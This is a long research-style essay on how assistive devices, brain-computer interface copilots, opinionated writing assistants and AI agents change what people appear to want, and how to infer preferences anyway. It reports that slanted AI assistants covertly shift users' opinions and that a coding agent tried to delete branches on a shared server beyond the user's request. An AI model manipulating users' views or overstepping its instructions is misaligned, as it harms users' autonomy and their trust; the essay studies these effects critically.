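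Practice with a device can also make a setting seem better than it is. In *The impact of gait pattern personalization* (Luciani, Poggensee and colleagues, 2026), ten people wore an exoskeleton that moved their legs through three walking patterns: a personalised one, an average one, and one chosen at random from the same database. Participants' ratings did not differ significantly between the patterns, but participants found later trials more comfortable and natural than the first, whatever the pattern. An assistant that tried patterns one after another and kept the best-rated one would therefore tend to reject whichever it tried first. It could guard against this by repeating the first pattern at the end. With only ten people, the study could easily have missed a small benefit of personalisation.

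### When both sides are learning

In these studies, the wearer was adapting to a machine that mostly stayed the same. In co-adaptation, a person and a machine each learn from and adjust to the other at the same time. *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023) studied this in three experiments with 20 people each. Participants used a mouse or touchscreen to make a bar on a screen as short as possible. The bar's height depended on both their own action and the machine's, which they couldn't see. The machine had its own quantity to minimise, which depended on the same two actions but was lowest at a different combination.

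In the first experiment, the machine adjusted its action during each trial to lower its cost function. When it adjusted slowly, play settled at a Nash equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own action. When it adjusted quickly, it responded to each movement almost at once, so people could in effect choose its action as well as their own, and play settled at a point that was better for them.

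In the second experiment, the machine followed a rule that set its action according to the person's. It tried two versions of the rule that differed by a constant and used the results to estimate how the person responded. It then switched to the rule that would be best for it if the person kept responding that way. People adapted to the new rule, and the machine estimated their response again. Over several rounds, the person and the machine moved towards a point where each correctly predicted how the other would respond. This outcome was also better for the people and worse for the machine.

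In the third experiment, the machine changed how strongly its action depended on the person's. It tried two strengths, measured its own cost under each, and moved towards the one with the lower cost, without ever estimating what the person wanted. By the end, the machine's cost was not significantly different from the lowest possible, and the people's costs had risen. People were still responding about as well as anyone could to the rule they faced, but the machine had found a rule under which their best response kept its cost low.

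A small calculation shows how this can work. Suppose the woman in the exoskeleton wants a total thrust of 10 from her legs and the motor together, but also dislikes effort. If she supplies h and the motor supplies m, her discomfort is

(h + m − 10)² + h².

If the motor always supplies 4, her discomfort is lowest when she supplies 3, where it is 9 + 9 = 18. If the motor instead matches whatever she does, so that m = h, her discomfort is (2h − 10)² + h², which is lowest when she supplies 4, where it is 4 + 16 = 20. The motor supplies 4 in both cases, but when it matches her, each unit of her effort adds two units of thrust, so she works harder and is slightly worse off. A company that wanted its customers to exercise more could find such a rule by trial and error, without knowing anything about what they want.

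Someone who tried to infer her preferences from the two numbers could easily go wrong. Suppose an observer knows the form of her discomfort but not how much she minds effort, and writes it as

(h + m − 10)² + w · h².

If the observer sees h = 4 and m = 4 and assumes that the motor's contribution was fixed, her choice is optimal when w = 0.5, so she seems to mind effort half as much as she does. The observer would get the correct value, 1, by knowing that the motor was matching her. A record of her capability state therefore has to include both what the device did and how it would have responded if she had acted differently. With this information, an observer can benefit from a change in the device's rule, since it works like a change of environment.

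This kind of inference assumes that people respond optimally to each rule, and Chasnov and colleagues found that their participants roughly did. But those participants had a single quantity to minimise and could see it on the screen, whereas a person wearing an exoskeleton has to weigh fatigue against speed and comfort. The researchers also assigned the goal, so the experiments can't show whether adapting to a machine changes what people want.

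Chasnov and colleagues suggest that machines like theirs could be useful in exoskeletons because the machines don't have to estimate the wearer's preferences. The designer would instead choose a goal for the wearer's benefit, such as saving her energy. But the designer would then be deciding what is good for her. In Schäfer and colleagues' study, energy alone couldn't explain which settings people chose.

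### From neural activity to an intention

A brain-computer interface uses a program called a decoder to infer what someone is trying to do from signals that no one can interpret by eye. Researchers train the decoder on examples in which they already know the intention, usually because they told the person what to attempt.

In *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) worked with three people without paralysis and one man paralysed from the waist down. The participants wore electrodes on their scalps and controlled a cursor by making or attempting movements. The paralysed man attempted to move his left leg, his right leg or both legs to send the cursor left, right or up, and kept still to send it down.

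The decoder could have performed well by tracking participants' eyes instead of detecting the movements they attempted, because people look where they want the cursor to go and eye movements affect the recordings. To prevent this, Lee and colleagues displayed instructions such as "left leg" at random places around the screen. The cursor moved towards the words if the participant attempted that movement, so where someone was looking did not reveal which movement they were attempting. After this training, the researchers could not work out the target's position from the features the decoder had learned to use.

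Even when the user's goals are known, the training relies on assumptions about their behaviour. In *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) trained a cursor decoder on the assumption that the user always wanted to move straight towards the target and then hold still. That is reasonable in a game with one target on the screen, but less so for someone idly browsing the web.

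The decoder's output is often uncertain, so many systems combine it with a guess based on the situation:

P(intention | signal, context) ∝ P(signal | intention) · P(intention | context).

Suppose a man with a speech implant tries to say "walk". The signal from the implant is three times as likely for "walk" as for "work". But he has been talking about his office, so the language model gives "work" nine times the probability of "walk". The combined odds for "walk" are 3 to 9, a probability of 25%, so the system displays "work". If the signal had been 99 times as likely for "walk" as for "work", the probability of "walk" would have been 92%. The weaker the signal, the more the result depends on what people usually say in such situations.

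### Copilots that finish the movement

Signals from the scalp are weak, so Lee and colleagues added an AI copilot. It tracked the cursor's path, estimated which target the user was aiming for, and pulled the cursor towards the likely ones. They trained it by reinforcement learning on simulated signals. With its help, the paralysed man hit 4.3 times as many targets per minute, according to the preprint. The figure is 3.9 in the published paper's abstract, as quoted by Special Education Today.

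Most of the benefit came at the end of the movement. The copilot did not significantly reduce the time people took to first reach a target, but it cut the median time they then needed to settle on it from 4.74 seconds to 0.05 seconds. The movement toward a target is therefore better evidence of what the person wanted than the stop, which was largely due to the copilot.

Lee and colleagues point out that the copilot correctly inferred the goal on every successful trial, but this was almost guaranteed, because a trial counted as successful only if the cursor reached the right target. The copilot was also given all nine possible targets in advance. If someone wanted to rest the cursor on an empty part of the screen, a copilot like this might pull it to a nearby button, and the click log would then include a choice the person never made.

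A second copilot helped people use a robotic arm. It used a camera to find blocks and crosses on a table, picked up a block when the hand came within 2.54 centimetres of it, and put the block down when the hand came equally close to a cross. In a task with one block at a time, the paralysed man succeeded on 10 of 32 attempts with the copilot and none of 32 without it. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) reports that he moved four blocks to their places in about six and a half minutes, which he could not do without the copilot.

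The supplement to the published version, *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), describes some of the mistakes. In four of the man's seven attempts at the four-block task, the arm chose between nearby blocks using both their distance and the direction of his movement. This rule made it pick up the wrong block once and twice fail to put a block down. The researchers could tell that these were the arm's mistakes because they had told him which block to move. At home, where nobody would tell him what to pick up, the arm picking up the wrong cup would look the same as it picking up the one he wanted.

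The supplement mentions two other people with spinal cord injuries, whom the researchers tested for one day and excluded because the decoder worked poorly for them. Such people would most need a copilot, but the poor decoding would leave it with the least evidence of what they wanted.

Users care about control as well as success rates. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* describes systems in which a brain signal only starts the robot, which then does the whole task by itself. These systems can outperform direct control by the user, but users preferred to have more control. An assistant that measured its help by completed tasks would miss this preference.

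### Decoded words and private thoughts

Electrodes inside the brain give a much clearer signal. Card and colleagues describe a man whom ALS had left paralysed and unable to speak clearly. He used a speech implant at home for more than 3,800 hours. A neural network turned the activity in the speech area of his brain into probabilities for each speech sound, and language models found the most likely words. He communicated at an average of 56 words per minute, compared with about 6 when he typed with a head-controlled mouse.

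When the researchers asked him to repeat sentences from a screen, the system got more than 99% of the words right. In his own conversations, only he knew what he had meant to say, so he rated each sentence himself. Of 183,060 sentences, 53.3% were right immediately, he corrected another 12.9%, and he left 26.1% as mostly correct, including "he was also creating a video game for killer whales". Without his rating, a reader of the transcript could not tell that he had meant something else.

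His corrections depended on the system's guesses too. At first he could only choose among the five most likely sentences. Later he could replace single words with others from a list that suited the context, and then he could insert words or use a full keyboard. In the supplement to *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, he estimates that when he tries to correct a sentence, he gets it completely right 30 to 40% of the time. He also thinks most of his completely incorrect sentences come from his "obsession about trying to get the exact right word".

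This matters because the researchers retrained the decoder on sentences he had confirmed as correct, which is sensible, since a wrong sentence would teach it the wrong words. But if he is right about his failures, the sentences in which he chose his words most carefully are the most likely to be missing from the training data. Accuracy improved over the months, so any harm to the decoder was limited, but an assistant that learned his tastes from the confirmed sentences would get a blander picture of him.

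From the 361st day after surgery, the language model also used the man's recent sentences as context. This helps it follow a conversation, but it could reinforce a mistake. In the earlier example, the system displayed "work" when he tried to say "walk". If he doesn't correct the error and the system records "work" as something he said, it will give that word an even higher probability next time. If the system instead keeps the original signals and he tries the same word five times, the odds in favor of "walk" become 3⁵ to 9, or 243 to 9, and its probability rises to 96%. An assistant that learns about its user should therefore store what the decoder detected separately from what the language model added.

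A second signal from the user could provide another check. *Simultaneous speech and gesture decoding for multimodal communication in paralysis* reports that a single implant can decode attempted speech and gestures at the same time. A gesture that didn't fit the decoded sentence might show that the language model had guessed wrong.

Decoders can also pick up words that a person never meant to say. Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, studied four people with implants and found that imagining a word produces a weaker version of the neural activity that goes with trying to say it. Three of them used a system that decoded imagined sentences in real time. With a 50-word vocabulary, it got between 14% and 33% of words wrong. Two of them also tried a 125,000-word vocabulary, with error rates between 26% and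 54%. The users preferred imagining speech to attempting it because it took less effort.

The researchers then looked for inner speech that they hadn't asked for. When two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, the decoded numbers tended to rise as the count went on. When the researchers asked people to think about something like a favourite film quote, the decoded text was mostly gibberish. So implants of this kind can pick up some of a train of thought, but they cannot read out the whole of it.

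To infer what a user wants, an assistant must distinguish what she thinks from what she says. If she thinks of three replies and decides against two, an assistant that treated all three as statements would count the rejected ones as evidence of what she wants. Kunz and colleagues found a component of neural activity that distinguishes trying to speak from imagining it. They trained a decoder to treat imagined sentences as silence, and in tests on recorded data it ignored them while still decoding attempted speech well. For people who would rather use inner speech, they tested a keyword that the user imagines to unlock the system. With one participant, the system was right 98.75% of the time about whether she was thinking of the keyword.

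### Replies the user only has to choose

Some implant users can choose a reply suggested by AI instead of composing their own. In 2024, Synchron, which makes a brain-computer interface, announced a chat feature that uses OpenAI's models to suggest replies. According to NBC San Diego, the feature can base its suggestions on text, audio and images. Futurism's *Nonverbal Elon Stan* describes Brad Smith, who has ALS and a Neuralink implant. When a friend asked what to give a girlfriend who loves horses, an AI suggested a bouquet of carrots, and Smith chose that reply, calling it "a creative and funny idea".

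His choice shows that he liked the joke, but not that he would have thought of it. It may not even show that he preferred it to what he would have written himself, because writing takes effort. Suppose the suggested reply is worth 2 to a user and his own would be worth 3, but the effort of composing it reduces that to 1. With β at 1, the Boltzmann formula gives a 73% chance that he takes the suggestion. An observer who ignored the effort would conclude that he likes the AI's replies better than his own, but if composing took no effort, he would take the suggestion only 27% of the time. The effort also depends on the device, so a man who goes from 6 words a minute to 56 may start rejecting suggestions he used to accept, even if his taste in replies hasn't changed.

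### When stimulation changes a taste

All of these interfaces record from the brain, whereas deep brain stimulation delivers electric current to part of it. There are signs that this can change what someone likes. A 2014 case report by Mantione, Figee and Denys describes a man treated this way for severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. Some months later he became devoted to the music of Johnny Cash, which had never interested him much, and stopped playing anything else. When the stimulator's battery ran down, he went back to his old favourites.

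A case report about one man can't rule out coincidence or a change of mood that affected his taste in music. But he could play the same records whether the current was on or off, so a change in his options doesn't explain the switch. If the stimulation did change his taste, tagging each choice with his capability state is not enough, because the formula still uses one reward function, r, where it would need a separate one, r_k, for each state. An assistant that combined his choices from both states would conclude that he liked Johnny Cash moderately, which was not true in either state.

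## How writing and thinking tools change what people say they want

The man with the brain stimulator showed his new taste in the records he played. When a writing assistant changes someone, the change usually shows first in what they say or write, which can change for several reasons. Suppose the town council asks residents whether it should build a cable car up the mountain. Last month the woman told a friend she opposed it. She now writes to the council with an assistant whose suggestions favour cable cars, and her letter supports the plan.

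Perhaps only her report has changed, because she accepted a few suggested sentences to finish the letter and still dislikes the idea of a cable car. Her beliefs may have changed, if the assistant told her that a cable car would halve the traffic on the mountain road. She may have gained a skill, if the assistant helped her work out that tickets would cost her less than hiring an exoskeleton. Or her values may have changed, so that she cares less about having the mountain to herself. In the formula for capability states, a new belief changes E_k, a new skill changes β_k, and a new value changes r, while a change in her report alone doesn't affect any of them.

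### Telling them apart

To find out which it was, a researcher could ask her again without the tool, after a few months, or after correcting any facts the tool got wrong. The researcher could also warn her about the tool's slant before she starts writing.

| What changed | What would show it | Evidence that AI tools cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Her report | She gives her old answer when she writes without the tool | Strong |
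| Her beliefs | The new answer outlasts the tool, but not a correction of the facts | Good within one sitting, scarce beyond that |
| Her skill | She does better on problems with known answers | Strong while she has the tool, limited afterwards |
| Her values | The new answer survives correct facts and months without the tool, and shows in choices that cost her something | No direct evidence |

Warning a writer that an AI assistant is slanted mainly tests whether she changed her mind because she trusted it. If she thought the assistant was neutral, the warning should make her discount its suggestions. Taking the tool away is a less conclusive test of whether a new preference was real than it seems. A man with a brain stimulator went back to his old records when the battery ran down, but his taste may really have been different while the stimulator was on.

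### Writing with a slanted assistant

The best-known experiment is by Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society, which took about six minutes. A third of them wrote unaided. The rest wrote with the language model GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. When a writer paused, the model suggested how to continue the sentence, and the writer could accept the suggestion word by word.

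Another 500 people then judged what each sentence argued. Writers with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. Each assistant shifted the opinions people expressed by an average of about half a standard deviation. Convenience explains some of this, since the effect was largest among people who finished in under 160 seconds. But people who took four to six minutes still shifted by about a third of a standard deviation, and participants wrote an average of 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words.

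A few minutes later, participants answered a survey without the assistant. Of those who had used the assistant that favoured social media, 45% said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written unaided. The two assistants shifted survey answers by 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations, less than half the shift in the writing. The smaller shift in the survey suggests that much of the change in the writing was in what people said rather than what they thought, although the two scales are too different to subtract one figure from the other. Even the shift in the survey may not be a change of mind, because people who have just argued a case may stick to it to be consistent.

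An assistant that learns what people want from such letters should allow for the tool's slant. Suppose that without a tool, 80% of the cable car's supporters and 20% of its opponents would write a favourable letter. If the council starts out thinking the woman is equally likely to be either, a favourable letter raises the probability that she is a supporter to 80%. If the slanted tool changes those figures to 90% and 45%, a favourable letter raises the probability to only 67%. An unfavourable letter makes it 85% likely that she is an opponent, because she wrote it against the tool's suggestions.

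Asking people whether the tool influenced them doesn't help much. In Jakesch and colleagues' study, only 30% of participants said the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced when it contradicted their views, and only 10% did when it agreed with them. The influence was present from the first sentence and didn't grow as the arguments accumulated, so new information probably wasn't the whole cause. Another possible explanation is self-perception theory, the idea that people without a firm opinion work out what they think partly from what they do, in this case from what they write.

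Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others followed this up with two more experiments, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some had an AI assistant that favoured it, and others only read a list of the AI's arguments before they began. The assistant moved people's opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, more than the list did. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of people who accepted none of the suggestions, so the effect doesn't require copying the text. The suggestions may still have influenced what these people typed.

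In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People with a slanted assistant moved from their earlier answers towards its position, while the control group didn't move. Scientific American reports that the shift appeared on all the topics. This is a little surprising if self-perception is the explanation, because many people already have firm views on the death penalty. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments weren't designed to identify the mechanism. People may have adjusted their opinions to avoid contradicting what they had written, or the slanted arguments may have come to mind more easily. In the second case, the shift should fade as people forget the arguments, but the experiments measured only short-term effects.

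A changed answer alone isn't enough to tell whether a person's beliefs or values have changed. Someone who changes her answer to "Is social media good for society?" may have new beliefs about what it does to teenagers, or she may now care less about teenagers and more about free speech. Researchers would have to ask her further questions about facts and priorities to find out which.

### Whether a warning helps

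Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. Vicente and Matute (2026), however, found in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* that a warning can work. Their participants judged whether images of tissue showed an invented disease, which depended on whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI recommended an answer for each of the first 60 images, and it was always wrong about one kind of image, where the split was a fairly close 60 to 40. Participants judged the last 25 images without the AI.

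In an experiment with 198 people, half read a warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. While the AI was on, they misjudged about 17% of the misleading images, compared with 30% for people who hadn't read the warning. After the AI was turned off, the two groups misjudged about 14% and 28%. The people who weren't warned had evidently picked up the AI's mistake and kept making it without the AI. In a third experiment, with 243 people, those who had both the AI and the warning still made more errors than those who never had the AI.

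The two sets of results may differ because people can check their judgment of a tissue sample by looking harder, but can't do the same for an opinion on the death penalty. Vicente and Matute also showed people some images that were half dark and half light, with no right answer. The warning made no significant difference to how often people leaned the way the AI had on these images. If this explanation is right, warnings will help least when people are asked what they want, because they often have nothing to check their answers against.

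Recognising a tool's mistakes doesn't always stop people from following its bad advice. In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, with 175 students, the AI was wrong 17% of the time. Students told nothing about its accuracy estimated 22%, which was closer than the estimates of those who had been told, yet they followed its bad advice most often.

### Judgements that drift towards the machine's

People can also absorb an AI's habits of judgement over many small decisions. Glickman and Sharot (*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, 2024) asked 50 people to look at groups of 12 faces, each group for half a second, and judge whether the average face was more sad or more happy. The average face was sadder in exactly half of the groups, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. They then trained a neural network on these answers, and it classified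 the groups as sad 65% of the time.

A new set of 50 people then did the task with this network. For each group of faces, they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could then change theirs. Their first answer was "sad" 49.9% of the time before they began seeing the network's answers, and 61% of the time by the last block of trials. People who saw other humans' answers instead did not shift in this way. When the researchers presented the network as another person, its influence was weaker, so part of the effect depends on people thinking that the answers come from an AI.

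The network exaggerated the bias because the answers it learned from were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on random answers that leaned towards "sad" by three percentage points, it labelled every face "sad". When they trained it on accurate answers with the same lean, it reproduced the lean without exaggerating it. If a program can't predict people's answers from the faces, it is right most often if it always gives the more common answer.

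Data about preferences are often inconsistent. If 53% of residents would choose the park over the cable car, and nothing known about them helps predict which residents those are, a program that predicts each resident's most likely choice will predict the park for everyone. A Boltzmann model would preserve the 53% by giving each option a probability, but an assistant that used it to recommend each resident's most likely choice would still recommend the park to everyone. If those recommendations then shift what people say they want, the next round of data will contain a larger majority for the park.

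The same process can make people more accurate. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, 120 people estimated what share of a cloud of dots was moving to the right, again answering before they saw the algorithm's estimate. Their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points after they worked with an accurate algorithm. After they worked with one that overestimated by about 25 points, their own overestimation rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points. Relative to how much people's answers varied, the two algorithms influenced them equally, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

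These changes were in how people judged faces and dots, so they were closer to changes of belief or skill than of value. A related experiment tested whether social judgements change too. It used pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion, in which 85% of "financial managers" were white men. After seeing them, people more often picked white men when asked who in a line-up was most likely to be a financial manager.

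A slanted writing tool can push people towards a prejudice or against it. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, descriptions written by GPT-3.5 strengthened people's stereotyped choices about men and women when the descriptions reinforced the stereotypes, and reversed those choices when the descriptions challenged them. The effect was very large, but it compares choices made before the AI's help with choices made during it, so a change only in what people reported would be enough to explain it.

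### Better with the tool, unchanged without it

Nothing so far shows that using AI changes how well people think in general, and the one experiment here that tested this over several weeks found no sign of it. In *Efficiency Without Cognitive Change*, Benítez, Ceballos and colleagues (2025) gave 30 adults eight tasks over four weeks, including a crossword, a trivia quiz and a set of arithmetic and logic problems. Half of them could use ChatGPT, and this group scored between 1.0 and 1.45 standard deviations higher on those three tasks. Before and after the four weeks, everyone also took four parts of a standard intelligence test, such as arithmetic and vocabulary, without AI. The changes in their scores did not differ significantly between the groups.

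Benítez and colleagues describe their study as a pilot. With 15 people per group, it could reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation, so it could easily have missed a moderate gain or loss. Their test statistics also imply 31 participants, not 30. Eight sessions of an hour or less would be unlikely to change anyone's general ability by any method. Still, the result is compatible with Glickman and Sharot's finding that people who worked with an accurate algorithm improved. Those people got better at one narrow judgement after seeing the right answer dozens of times, whereas a person who asks ChatGPT for a crossword answer gets little practice at finding it herself.

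Help that works only while it is present is fairly easy to account for when inferring preferences. Suppose the woman is choosing between two season tickets for the cable car, and picks the better-value one more often when an assistant does the sums. An observer who knows when she had the assistant can attribute the difference to arithmetic, as in the earlier example of help that raises β. Without that knowledge, the observer will think she cares more about money on some days than on others.

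### When the other person has the AI

A tool can change someone's choices even if they never use it. Shen, Karpus and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Asymmetric AI Assistance on Decision-Making in Social Dilemmas*, paired strangers online to play one of two games for points. In some pairs, one player could ask a chatbot for advice, and both players knew it. The researchers analysed data from 484 people.

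In the Trust Game, the first player can stop at once, which gives each player 10 points, or trust the second player. The second player then either gives each of them 15 points or takes 30 and leaves the first with nothing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players choose at the same time. They get 20 points each if both cooperate and 10 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets 30.

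The chatbot made no statistically significant difference to how often people cooperated, but the groups of about 50 were too small to rule out an important effect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players with the chatbot cooperated 28% of the time, compared with 48% and 36% for the two roles in pairs without one.

People's expectations did change. In the Trust Game, 82% of second players expected the first player to cooperate when neither had the chatbot, but only 53% did when the first player had it. The paper's chart and discussion give conflicting results for when the second player had it. Players also rated the game less fair when the second player, who can take everything, had the chatbot.

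A small change in expectations can reverse a choice. Suppose a first player in the Trust Game cares only about her own points. Trusting her partner is worth 15 points times the chance that he shares, so it beats the 10 points she is sure to get by stopping only if that chance is above two-thirds. If she puts it at 80%, she trusts him. If hearing about his chatbot lowers her estimate to 60%, she stops. Shen and colleagues' first players did not become significantly more pessimistic. But if one did, an assistant that recorded only her own tools would record no change in her capability state and might infer that she had become less cooperative. It would also need to record which tools the people around her had and whether she knew about them.

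### Beliefs and regrets in real conversations

Experiments with slanted assistants show what a tool can do when researchers set it up to persuade. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use by analysing 1.5 million conversations with Claude from a single week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. AI models rated the conversations so that nobody had to read users' messages.

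The ratings covered three kinds of harm: the user comes to hold false beliefs, makes value judgements that aren't really her own, or acts against her values. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured whether a conversation had the potential to cause these harms, since a transcript rarely shows what the user did next. Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, and severe potential for the other two was rarer. Counting moderate cases too, the share was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and below 1% in those about software development.

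The researchers also looked for evidence that the harm had happened, and found signs of false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of actions against the user's values in 0.018%. Some people sent messages that the AI had written for them and later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". In the terms used here, each of those messages is a changed report sent under the user's name. An assistant that learned a user's taste from their sent messages would be learning partly from its own writing.

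Sharma and colleagues detected no cases of distorted value judgements. This is weak evidence that none occur, because someone whose values have changed has no obvious reason to complain, and a single conversation contains no record of what she valued before. They point out that their other figures are probably underestimates for similar reasons. But the study has no comparison group, so we can't tell how many of these users would have reached the same false beliefs without AI. In many of the conversations rated moderate or severe for false beliefs, users sought confirmation of what they already suspected.

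Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm than to the average conversation. Sharma and colleagues suggest this may reflect a conflict between what people like at the time and what is good for them later, or a lasting wish to let someone else decide. Training on immediate ratings can't distinguish between these explanations, because the ratings are collected before any regret would appear. The share of such conversations in user feedback seemed to rise from late 2024 to late 2025, though the kind of people who leave feedback may also have changed.

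### Preferences made on the spot

To say that a tool changed what someone wants, we need to know what she wanted before, but she may not have had a preference yet. In the early 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets, such as a 90% chance of winning $4 and a 30% chance of winning $12. Many people chose the safer bet but asked for a higher price to sell the riskier one. Gamblers in a Las Vegas casino did the same. People seem to focus on the chance of winning when they choose a bet and on the size of the prize when they price one. Slovic later argued that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, using whatever the question brings to mind.

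An answer given before using the tool may also depend on how and when the question was asked. Perhaps the friend had just been complaining about building noise when the woman said she was against the cable car. Writing without a tool can also change the opinion people express. Jakesch and colleagues' control group tended to start with two favourable sentences about social media and end with a critical conclusion, so what they seemed to think depended partly on how much they had written. Trainable hearing aids pose a similar problem, since the volume people settle on depends on the aid's starting setting.

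Asking people afterwards what they used to think is unreliable. When Jakesch and colleagues did this at the end of their study, they found that the slanted assistants had also shifted people's recollections, by 14% of a standard deviation. Williams-Ceci and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people for their opinions weeks in advance. Their control group's average opinion did not change, which suggests that people don't make up their opinions entirely anew each time they are asked. However, the average can also stay the same when individual opinions shift in opposite directions.

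People probably construct more of a preference when they have less experience with the thing they are asked about. The woman has spent hundreds of afternoons in the park, so a few suggested sentences are unlikely to change whether she likes it, but she had hardly thought about cable cars before the council asked. An assistant could get a better baseline by asking her about the plan in different ways and at different times, such as whether she supports it, what she would pay for a ticket, and whether she would give up the quiet path for it. If her answers agree and later change together, the tool may have changed a value she already had. If they disagreed from the start, she had no settled view, and the assistant's suggestions may have helped her form one.

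## What delegation to AI agents shows about preferences

The woman who used an AI assistant to write to the council still read the letter and sent it herself. If she delegates the task to an AI agent, software that can browse, send email or buy things by itself, she may never see the letter. She gives an instruction, then approves, corrects, interrupts or stays silent while the agent works. An observer who used to infer what she wants from her own actions now has only her reactions to what the agent does.

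Suppose a woman who takes walks to the park tells an AI agent to book her a Saturday on a mountain. The agent compares forty guided walks, picks one and asks her to confirm, and she taps "approve". Each walk to the park took her an afternoon, so she probably wouldn't have gone if she hadn't wanted to. Approving the agent's choice takes only a second, so it is probably weaker evidence that she wants to go on that walk.

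### What Muse and Dots ask

Meta and OpenAI both launched personal agents in September 2026. Meta says its agent, Muse, can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for its user (Ortutay, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, 2026). Muse draws up its own plan and starts work once the user authorises it, while a second agent, Sentinel, helps stop it from doing anything the user hasn't approved (Schenck, *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse*, 2026). The user must approve each purchase separately, even after connecting the shop and saving a payment method (GeekRadar, *Meta launches Muse in the UK*, 2026).

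OpenAI's agents, called Dots, work continuously and look for ways to help before the user asks. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of an agent that notices a television the user bought is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (Bonk, 2026) describes a Wallet feature that OpenAI added in November 2026, which lets its agents buy things for users.

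OpenAI and Meta both say their agents learn what users want. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, a dot, the company's agent, starts with what ChatGPT remembers about the user and learns how she likes to work. She decides what it may do alone, reviews its work and gives feedback. She can also state preferences directly through Custom Rules, a feature listed in OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). OpenAI's Japanese launch page, *dots のご紹介* (2026), adds that a dot picks up the user's way of thinking and the quality of work she expects. Meta's *Introducing Muse* describes an agent that learns from conversations and reflects on what matters to the user.

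Requiring the user's approval at checkout mainly protects their money. This is sensible, since most consumers say they don't trust AI enough to let it spend for them (Sataua, 2026, *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out*). But it means that approval grants permission to spend, and an agent that also treats it as evidence of the user's taste is using it for another purpose.

### What each signal supports

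An instruction is the most direct evidence of what the woman is trying to achieve, but it leaves a lot out. "Book me a Saturday on the mountain" could mean an expensive walk or a cheap one, crowded or quiet, and she would be happy with only some of these. An agent that fills in the gaps wrongly can do damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a project's code. The agent tried to delete versions on a shared server, though the user may have meant only those on their own computer.

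People choose their instructions to suit the agent. The AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) reports that some software developers, once they had agents, shifted towards the kinds of tasks the agents did well. If a woman often asks her agent for bookings and never for advice about her sister, she may still care a great deal about her sister but think the agent is bad at advice.

An agent usually learns more from a correction than from an approval. When she asks for "the same walk, but with fewer people", it learns a feature she cares about and which way she wants it to change. However, she can correct only what she notices. If she stops as soon as the plan is good enough, the final plan will depend on what the agent first proposed, just as the result depended on the starting point with the trainable hearing aids.

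An interruption shows that she thought it worth stopping the agent, but not why. She may dislike the walk, or she may need her computer back.

To see how little an approval can reveal, suppose the agent starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that she would like the walk it picked. If she checks the details, she approves only if she likes it. If she doesn't check, she approves anyway. When she checks a fraction c of requests,

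P(likes it | approves) = 1 / (1 + (1 − c)).

If she always checks, her approval makes it certain that she likes the walk. If she checks one request in five, her approval raises the probability from 50% to only 56%. A rejection is much stronger evidence, because in this example she rejects a request only if she has checked it and doesn't like it.

More approvals may not help an agent learn what a user likes. Suppose she approves ten walks of the same kind. If there is a one-in-five chance that she looks at each walk, independently of the others, she would probably have rejected at least one if she disliked that kind, so the agent can be 90% sure that she likes it. But if one user in five always looks and the others never do, the agent can be only 56% sure, the same as after one approval, because someone who never looks would approve ten bad walks as readily as one.

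Silence is even weaker evidence. Suppose the agent books the walk without asking. She will object only if she notices that something is wrong and thinks cancelling is worth the trouble. If she would notice a bad booking 20% of the time, and would then object half the time, her silence raises the probability that she likes the walk from 50% to 53%. After the walk she knows what it was like but can no longer cancel it, so whether she asks for another one would be better evidence.

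Claude Code's users accept 93% of its requests for permission, and Anthropic says that people stop paying close attention when they are asked this often. In the simple model above, someone who checked every request and liked 93% of the actions would produce that figure, as would someone who checked one request in five and liked only 65% of the actions.

### How supervision changes with experience

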